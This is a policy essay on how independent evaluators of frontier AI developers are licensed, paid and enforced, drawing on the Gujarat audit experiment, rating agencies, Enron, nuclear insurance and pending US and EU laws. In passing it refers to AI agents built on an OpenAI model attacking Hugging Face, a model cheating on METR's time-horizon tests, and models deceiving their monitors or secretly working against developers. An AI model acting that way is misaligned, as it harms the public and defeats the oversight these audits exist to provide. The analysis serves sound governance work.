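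The law treats accountants differently from other evaluators. A licensed accounting firm that follows its profession's rules counts as meeting the law's independence and competence requirements, and complaints against it go to the California Board of Accountancy. This uses an established disciplinary system, but the profession's code was not written to test whether someone understands how an AI model might deceive its monitors. The agency may therefore have to rely on accountants' own judgement of what they are competent to audit.

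California has therefore done more on approving evaluators than on setting the standard they apply. A government that wanted to tie a grant to an IVO's finding would still have to define a pass. Approving evaluators will also cost money. In 2025 the Government Operations Agency estimated that running an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

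In June 2026, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft federal bill that would go further by having CAISI license IVOs, set their qualifications, receive their audit results and discipline those that broke the rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, describes the draft and quotes a policy framework in which Anthropic asked governments to publish standards for evaluators and explore a licensing system.

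### The evaluators' own standards, and certificates that cross borders

Evaluators have begun writing their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter and Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance both concern how evaluators should work. Neither sets the level of danger at which a model should fail an evaluation. A public authority should set that threshold, since the public bears much of the risk.

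Evaluators know better than any official which conditions make a test worthless, so it makes sense for them to draft the rules on access. But they also have an interest in rules that their own organisations already meet and newcomers do not. OSHA's early rules favoured two incumbent laboratories by naming them. Working groups like California's reduce this risk only if someone other than the established evaluators and developers makes the final decision.

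Developers sell the same models around the world, so a separate audit in each country would make scarce specialists repeat the same work. Nearly 30 countries have backed a statement on independent evaluation, but mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's certificates, is much harder to agree to.

To accept each other's certificates, countries would first need the same standard, or standards close enough that passing one implies passing the other. They would also have to trust each other's approval of evaluators. Accreditation bodies for ordinary laboratories build this trust by inspecting one another, so that people in one country can rely on a report from an accredited laboratory in another. In the PIP case, a single weak inspection opened every EU market at once, so a country that accepts foreign certificates needs a quick way to challenge one and warn other countries.

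Secrecy also makes it harder for countries to recognize each other's AI evaluations. Some of the most important tests concern biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a government may refuse to show another how it ran them. The other country would then have to accept the result without seeing the evidence. Close allies might do this, but the United States and China seem very unlikely to. Countries that are not close allies might still accept each other's audits of simpler matters, such as whether a developer reported its incidents.

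### Is there a profession to license?

In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* records a milder concern from the Business Software Alliance, which noted that the industry was still developing and that audits were costly.

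The trade associations are largely right about the present. METR's investigation at OpenAI and its work inside Anthropic each relied on a handful of people. If a government introduced strict licensing for evaluators now, few organisations would qualify, and developers would have to wait for them.

After the PIP scandal, the EU tightened its rules for medical devices and required notified bodies to requalify. Too few had requalified to handle the work, and in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 and 2028. If public support for AI depended on a certificate, a similar shortage of evaluators would delay projects for reasons unrelated to their safety, and politicians would come under pressure to waive the requirement.

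One argument is that people won't train for a profession without work in it, and that legal requirements often create that work. American company audits are the usual example. Federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required many companies to have independent audits, but the profession adopted its first formal auditing standards only after 1938, when investigators found that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported millions of dollars of inventory that did not exist.

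That example only partly supports the reply. Accountants had professional bodies and state licences decades before the federal requirement, so the law enlarged a profession that already existed. The standards also came only in response to a major fraud, whereas a government would want AI standards in place before a failure.

The trade associations' objection is a better argument against requiring deep audits immediately than against creating a register of auditors. They asked for auditors with proven credentials, a duty of confidentiality and consequences for misconduct, and AB 1405 provides some of that. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly concluded from their letter that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

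A government could start by approving evaluators only for tasks they can already do, as OSHA does when it recognises a laboratory for some tests and not others. It might approve SecureBio to assess biological risks and a security company to try to steal model weights, without approving either to judge whether a model is secretly working against its developer. Public support could depend on the first two checks while the third remained a subject of research. The government would have to avoid treating a pass on both as proof that the developer was safe in general.

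## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

A competent, licensed evaluator may still go easy on a developer that chose it and pays its fees. The best evidence on this comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who chose and paid environmental auditors, then measured the effects on the audits and the pollution (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

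### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and water, and reports to the state's pollution board. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

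The sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 240 stayed under the old system. For the other 233, Duflo and colleagues made four changes:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool;
- they sent engineers from technical colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, they paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

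They also repeated some readings at plants under the old system to check how honest its audits were. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the limit for soot and dust, most of them only just. The repeat readings showed that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The auditing firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution at the plants they were assigned to, so better auditors joining the new scheme cannot explain the result.

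Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The pollution board usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when a plant was more than ten times over the limit, but seldom when it was only slightly over, so most plants had little to fear from an honest report. A few very dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the average fall, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

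Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still misreport if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would do less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win work. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

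### What carries over to AI

The repeat readings worked because an engineer could return to the same chimney within a couple of weeks and measure the same pollutant. A second evaluator can likewise rerun a test of an AI system's hacking skill. But two careful evaluators might disagree about whether the system would deceive its developer, and nobody could tell which was right. Paying evaluators for accuracy would then reward them for guessing what the second evaluator would conclude.

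Randomly assigning evaluators is also harder in frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had about 40 auditing firms doing similar work. Frontier AI has a handful of evaluators with different specialities, and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases.

Evaluators who joined the field because they worry about AI may be less willing to falsify a result than firms selling cheap pollution audits. But the same Gujarat firms reported differently under the two systems, which shows that an auditor's honesty can depend heavily on how it is hired, paid and checked.

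### Rating agencies and Arthur Andersen

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's gave higher ratings until 1974, when Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers and raised its ratings to match. Standard & Poor's raised ratings where it expected larger fees or the bonds were of lower quality.

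Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that when an agency's employee thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. An agency lost business immediately if it was strict, but might not be punished for lax ratings for a decade. Duflo and colleagues cite research finding that one agency's internal monitoring staff judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients, so the agency had better information than its ratings showed.

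Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, say that Andersen ignored Enron's misconduct to avoid upsetting a valuable client. When an accounting specialist at Andersen objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. The risk to its reputation was not enough to make Andersen stand up to Enron, and Andersen collapsed in 2002.

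Clients in both industries still paid their evaluators after the reforms. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to charge in advance, so that an agency would earn something even if the bank used another agency's rating. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 exposed agencies to more lawsuits and closer supervision. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain securities, but the final law ordered a study instead, and regulators never introduced the assignments.

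Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found no evidence that the law made corporate bond ratings more accurate. Agencies responded to its heavier penalties by giving lower ratings and more false warnings. If AI evaluators reacted the same way, they would fail more safe developers, which could weaken the incentive to be safe. But the study did not cover the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis.

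After Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and gave independent directors the job of hiring the auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

The evidence for inspecting auditors is better. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the Oversight Board could inspect with auditors in countries that refused it access. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to report weaknesses in a client's controls and doubts about its survival. Repeat checks may therefore help even where the client still pays.

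### Trying three evaluators

In the earlier example, the subsidy was 300, being safe cost 200, and a safe developer passed with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. Now suppose a developer can hire three evaluators and use any pass it gets. If their judgements are independent, an unsafe developer gets at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. These figures are illustrative and ignore evaluators' fees.

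| Rule for passing | Safe developer passes | Unsafe developer passes | Gain in expected subsidy from being safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 95% | 20% | 225 |
| Any one of two | 99.8% | 36% | 191 |
| Any one of three | 99.99% | 49% | 154 |
| At least two of three | 99% | 10% | 267 |
| All three | 86% | 0.8% | 255 |

One extra attempt makes the scheme fail, since 191 is less than the cost of 200. With three attempts, the subsidy would have to rise to about 391. But the same three evaluators give a stronger incentive than one if the government counts all their verdicts. It could require developers to register every evaluation before it starts, so that they cannot hide a failure.

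If all three evaluators make the same mistakes, a developer gains nothing by trying another, and the government gains nothing by hiring one. The arithmetic also assumes that developers don't know which evaluator is most lenient. Over time they would find out and go to that one first, and the others would lose business unless they relaxed their standards too.

### How AI evaluators are paid now

METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, including its investigation at OpenAI. It relies mainly on donations. In *Updates*, METR reports about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. Its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC (2026), which cites METR's tax filing. The two figures are not fully comparable because donors may pay out a commitment over several years.

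METR has become stricter about its donors. During an earlier fundraising drive, its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR would take money from individual employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and only for less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier developer. It still gets a significant amount of free model access from these developers, who could withdraw it.

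Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the donations it had raised. Barnes says METR has to compete for them with the companies it assesses, where pay has soared.

Other evaluators have different financial interests. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30, CNBC reports. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI's funders include current and former employees of frontier developers and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. An AI insurer could benefit if audits became standard.

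Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work of Faculty, its AI business. Anthropic says it does this because the work is important and urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Its terms bar independent evaluators from holding shares in the developer or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Accenture does not meet the second condition. It also earns money by helping clients adopt Anthropic's models, under a partnership the companies announced in December 2025. Andersen had a similar conflict at Enron, because a harsh audit risked losing it consulting work as well as the audit contract.

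An evaluator's staff can have conflicts of interest too. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators often recruit from AI companies, whose former employees may hold shares they cannot yet sell. Other staff may hope to work for a developer later. An evaluator could require its staff to disclose their shares and stay off assessments of former employers. A waiting period before staff can join a developer they have assessed would also help, though it might make hiring harder.

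An evaluator that refuses payment is still not fully independent, because it needs developers to give it access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). The same article reports on a letter from more than 200 researchers and evaluators that asks developers to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. If all these groups could publish, a developer would have less to gain from excluding one critic.

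### Other ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. The nonprofit would also rotate evaluators and give them a protected way to report interference.

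Paying evaluators from a shared fund would prevent a developer from dismissing its evaluator, but under a voluntary scheme the developer could stop contributing instead. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, start the fund, which would make it easier for developers to use their contributions as leverage. A compulsory levy would be safer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American auditors, already gets most of its money from fees that the law requires listed companies and brokers to pay.

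A government could collect a levy and also assign the evaluators. This is closest to the Gujarat experiment and leaves the developer the least control. But officials who want a project to go ahead might choose a lenient evaluator. Assigning qualified evaluators at random would reduce that risk, if there were enough of them.

Philanthropy has let METR work without developers' money, but donors may lose interest or be unwilling to pay for routine checks that a law requires of very rich companies. Donors can also have stakes in the industry. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a source of support, and the fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. This doesn't show that he influenced METR's work, but donations need conflict-of-interest rules too.

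In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) propose funding different jobs from different sources. Developers could fund shared testing tools, but only non-industry money would fund the standards that define what counts as safe. Developers would also commit money and access together for several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad report.

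A rule against any industry money for standards may be stricter than necessary. A tax on developers is also industry money, but developers cannot stop paying it when they dislike a standard. The source of the money matters less than whether developers can decide who receives it and whether it continues.

### Insurers and the nuclear industry

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative to evaluators that developers choose and pay. An insurer that approved an unsafe developer would have to pay for the damage with its own money. It could assess the developer itself or hire an evaluator, and charge a higher premium for a worse result.

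This would work best for losses that insurers can afford. In the earlier example, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of $10 trillion in damage. If the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer expects to lose $1 million, so it has little reason to spend more than that on prevention, although the expected damage to society is $10 billion. A higher limit would help, but no insurer could cover most of the damage. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that underestimated the risk could offer a lower price for years before anything went wrong.

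The American nuclear industry combines insurance with inspection by other operators. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect and rate each plant about every two years. INPO does not publish the ratings, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives, who can pressure poor performers.

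Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the operators, also considers the ratings when setting plants' premiums, and it requires its members to belong to INPO. It covers damage to the plants and the cost of outages. A separate scheme covers harm to the public. If an accident at any plant exhausts that scheme's first layer of cover, every operator may have to pay more than $150 million per reactor. Operators therefore have a direct financial interest in each other's safety.

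The companies that INPO inspects fund it, but a plant that dislikes its rating cannot switch to a competing inspector. Even with this monopoly and its links to insurance, INPO needed a regulator that could close a plant. In the 1980s it repeatedly criticised Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, without getting the changes it wanted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and the company's top executives left the next year.

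American plants became more reliable in the decades after 1979, but federal rules also became stricter, so INPO deserves only part of the credit. Neither INPO nor the regulator prevented a serious lapse at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

An AI version of the nuclear industry's peer inspections would be harder to run. Most nuclear operators in 1979 sold electricity in separate territories and had little to lose by showing each other how they worked. AI developers compete for the same customers and would not want a rival's engineers reading their training records. They could share an insurer and an outside inspector without using each other's staff. They would also need a rule like the nuclear industry's that made each developer pay for a disaster at another, since a developer might otherwise be content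 to see a rival fail.

### Would a market favour speed over safety?

Andrew Freedman's organisation, Fathom, wants a voluntary version of Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the builder, tester and standard-setter are three separate entities. Freedman has argued that this would separate the facts about a system from political choices about what to do with them. He accepts that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue might start "rubber-stamping stuff", as he told CNBC, and says government oversight is needed to prevent it.

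Scholl, replying to an article by Freedman, says evaluators in a market would do the minimum the government required and otherwise compete on speed and cost. Rating agencies had government recognition too, and it did not stop them from pleasing their clients. The threat of losing a licence may also be too distant to matter. An evaluator that discounts future money at 10% a year would value a $100 million loss ten years away at about $39 million today, even if it were certain to be caught.

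Freedman could reply that buyers will prefer developers with a trustworthy certificate, so evaluators will need to protect their reputations. Scholl answers that some buyers will be happy with a weak check. Someone buying a building wants strict fire rules because they might be inside during a fire, but much of the harm from an AI system could fall on people who never bought it.

Scholl has the stronger case against licensing alone. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors could lose their certification for false reports, but they still passed many plants that were over the pollution limit. However, Scholl is criticising a market in which evaluators compete for clients, and private evaluators can work under other rules. In Gujarat, the same private firms reported much more honestly when a central pool paid them, plants could no longer choose them and engineers repeated some of their readings.

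Scholl objects that assigning evaluators at random removes the competition meant to improve their methods. A government could restore some of that competition by giving more assignments and better pay to evaluators whose findings held up when someone else repeated the work. Evaluators would then compete on accuracy, and a developer's opinion of them would no longer affect their income. This would be difficult in areas such as deception, where nobody yet knows how to tell which evaluator was right.

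## What obliges developers to submit, and what follows from a bad finding

Even an honest evaluator achieves little if a developer can refuse the examination or ignore the result. American developers could do both in 2026 without breaking a federal law, though six companies had promised the White House that they would allow outside examinations. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor from 2028, and EU law already requires evaluations. A bill in Congress would let the government suspend a dangerous model.

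### From a pledge to an emergency order

Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring and an outside auditor or evaluator assess it, and put an independent board committee in charge of all this.

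Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The evaluator reports to the board committee, which should make sure the company fixes any problems. If they go unfixed, the company has broken a promise but no law. Trump called the accord morally binding.

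OpenAI cited the accord when it signed up its four assessors in November, but it might well have signed them up anyway, since Sam Altman had promised embedded evaluators more than two weeks before the accord was signed. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

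Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers and the first to require an outside audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must be audited annually. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* explains that the law covers companies that carry out only part of their development, deployment or operation of a model in Illinois, so it can apply to companies headquartered in other states.

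The auditor checks whether the company complies with its own safety framework, a published document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, so a company that promised less would find the audit easier to pass. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists rules on what the auditor may see and on publishing the results. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so a bad audit will probably hurt more through publicity than through the fine.

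The EU can impose much larger penalties. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. They can also skip them if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

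Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that refuses must still show the EU's AI Office how it complies with the AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict a model or order it off the EU market. For a company with turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million, a hundred times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation.

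### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would go furthest if Congress passed it. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it had five original cosponsors, including Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan, who had released the June draft with Obernolte.

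The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its requirements would increase with company size. A developer counts as "large" if it has taken more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, as in Illinois, but the government would set minimum requirements for the framework. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result.

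A "very large" developer, defined as one that has taken more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to retain an IVO licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, not just whether the developer followed its own rules, and would cover models used only internally. It would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, and the public would get a redacted version. Officials could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions that looked too broad.

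Unlike the Illinois law, this bill defines "adequate." Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a low bar for a very useful model. In the earlier example, where the expected damage was $10 billion, a model with expected benefits of $50 billion would pass even if the developer had refused to buy the $3 billion precaution that would have removed the risk. A stricter test would require the developer to have taken every precaution worth its cost.

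After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to say what it would do, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. The government would receive a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion within 30 days of the report. A developer that denied access or misled the government could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, but rejecting the IVO's advice is not on the bill's list of violations. The bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill this gap, although the phrase could refer to correcting the IVOs.

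The consequences are much more severe if the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The IVO must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, then for renewable 90-day periods. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated it could go to prison for up to ten years.

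These powers would cover a model that its developer never intended to release, such as the OpenAI model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It is less clear whether the Secretary could have used them in time. An outage and a security investigation in early July were warning signs, but they fell short of proving that the model was about to cause a catastrophe. In such a case, the bill gives the government plenty of information but little power to require a fix.

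| Arrangement | Who must submit | Examination | How often | Who sees the result | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies that volunteered | Whether internal controls work | No interval set | Board committee | The committee should see that the company fixes the problem |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | Auditor and developer; publication under the law's rules | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations |
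| EU AI Act and code of practice | Companies with models of systemic risk; signing the code is optional | Independent tests of the model, with two exceptions | Before a model goes on the market, and again as risks change | AI Office; public summaries where needed | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Compliance with a framework that meets federal minimums | Yearly | Redacted report to government and public | Up to $1 million a day for violations |
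| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether safeguards are adequate | At least every six months | Full report to government, redacted one to the public | A response within weeks; suspension only if the risk is imminent |

The bill also puts pressure on the IVO, which would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to act. Like Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentive, this penalty works only if the government discovers what the IVO missed. The Under Secretary could help by ordering extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings.

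Another clause would affect a government that wanted to tie support to safety. It would make the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit or put conditions on a developer's work because a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer might argue that this stopped an agency from withholding land or power for that reason, so Congress would be wise to exempt decisions about public support.

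The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk audits, disclosure and incident reports. The bill does not delay this ban, but the first federal audits would not be due until a year after enactment. The IVO assessments could start later still, up to a year after the government licensed the first IVO with capacity for a client, so Illinois might have to drop its audit before anything replaced it.

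### Should a failed evaluation stop a release?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave different answers within eight days of each other. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published on 2 June, would require large developers to hire an auditor every year. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would also have to submit their most capable models to it before release. CAISI would test the models and recommend changes, but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

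In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique that borrows the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) describes Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework as "a sharply different answer". The framework proposes testing modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The government could block a release that failed testing or reverse one that had already happened.

The state of the science lends some support to OpenAI's position. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating, and a government should hesitate to ban a product based on such an estimate. But if nobody can stop a release, a bad result changes the developer's behaviour only through embarrassment, lost customers or the fear of a lawsuit. Both companies also have a stake in the outcome. OpenAI's position would let it keep control of its own releases, and Anthropic may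 expect to pass tests that would delay its rivals.

The power to reverse a release would also be more effective for some models than for others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off. But if it has published the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, copies will stay in use whatever the government orders, so the government has to decide before release. A government unwilling to delay every model might still require approval before a company publishes weights.

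Khan's main criticism is that the blueprint depends on methods nobody has built. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop those measurements later, with help from the companies it would be measuring. The blueprint also assumes a supply of certified assessors that does not exist, and it never defines the "severe risk" that its evaluations and liability rules depend on. Congress could cancel state laws much faster, in a single vote, and Khan warns of a gap in which the state rules are gone and the federal ones cannot yet work.

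The blueprint acknowledges some of this. It proposes that CAISI take on duties gradually and that public grants support new assessment organisations, a small piece of industrial policy for evaluators. Its deadline rule is harder to defend. Under it, an understaffed CAISI would let more models through unexamined, which gives developers no reason to lobby for its budget. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to examine, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry.

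The EU's code has a similar weakness, because it lets a company that cannot find an evaluator release a model without one. Blocking every release until an evaluator was free would repeat the shortage that followed Europe's tightening of medical device rules. One compromise would be to allow the release but withhold any public benefit from the company until the evaluation was complete.

### Legal protection as a reward

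Legislators have also tried to attract developers with protection from lawsuits. Under Dean Ball's proposal, a certified developer would escape most claims over other people's misuse of its models. Some 2025 drafts of California's SB 813 offered certified developers immunity, which would end an injured person's claim. Others offered a defence in court, which would let the developer rely on its certificate but give the claimant a chance to show that the developer deserved no protection.

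If a private evaluator grants immunity by mistake, a victim could be left without compensation. Immunity can also weaken the incentive to be safe. Suppose, as an illustration that does not come from the bill, that a safe developer expects to pay 50 in lawsuits and an unsafe one 300. Without certificates, being safe saves 250. Now suppose an evaluator grants immunity to developers that pass, and passes 95% of safe developers and 20% of unsafe ones, as in the earlier examples. The safe developer then expects to pay 2.5 and the unsafe one 240, so being safe saves only 237.5.

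Immunity has weakened the incentive, even though the evaluator is fairly good. A cash subsidy is worth the same to every developer that passes, but immunity is worth most to the developer that expects the most lawsuits. If Lₛ and Lᵤ are the expected liabilities of a safe and an unsafe developer, and a and b are their chances of passing, immunity strengthens the incentive only when

aLₛ > bLᵤ

With this evaluator, an unsafe developer's expected liability would have to be less than 4.75 times a safe one's, but in the example it is six times.

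A defence can give developers a stronger incentive to be safe. Suppose courts always accept a safe developer's certificate but reject half of those held by unsafe developers. An unsafe developer then expects to pay 270, and being safe saves 267.5, more than it would without certificates. This improvement depends on courts spotting false passes, so they would need access to the evidence behind the certificate. Ball's exceptions for recklessness and deceit have a similar effect.

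The enacted version of SB 813 kept state approval of evaluators but dropped the state standards that developers would have had to meet. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" for severe harm. This opposition carries some weight because OpenAI would benefit from such a safe harbor, but it does not rule out narrower protection.

The FRONTIER Act instead gives immunity to the evaluator. Someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Negligence, which a Paris court found in TÜV Rheinland's inspections of PIP, would not be enough. Immunity might keep small nonprofits in the field, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them, and it avoids the false warnings that rating agencies gave after the Dodd-Frank Act exposed them to heavier penalties. But losing its licence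 would be almost the only penalty an IVO faced for a careless pass.

### A lawsuit that needs no certificate

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack without waiting for an audit. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The suit relies on laws that were not written for AI, namely public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

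The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. If he won, the consequences could be larger than any penalty in the Illinois law. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, which is close to the economic case for intervention. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

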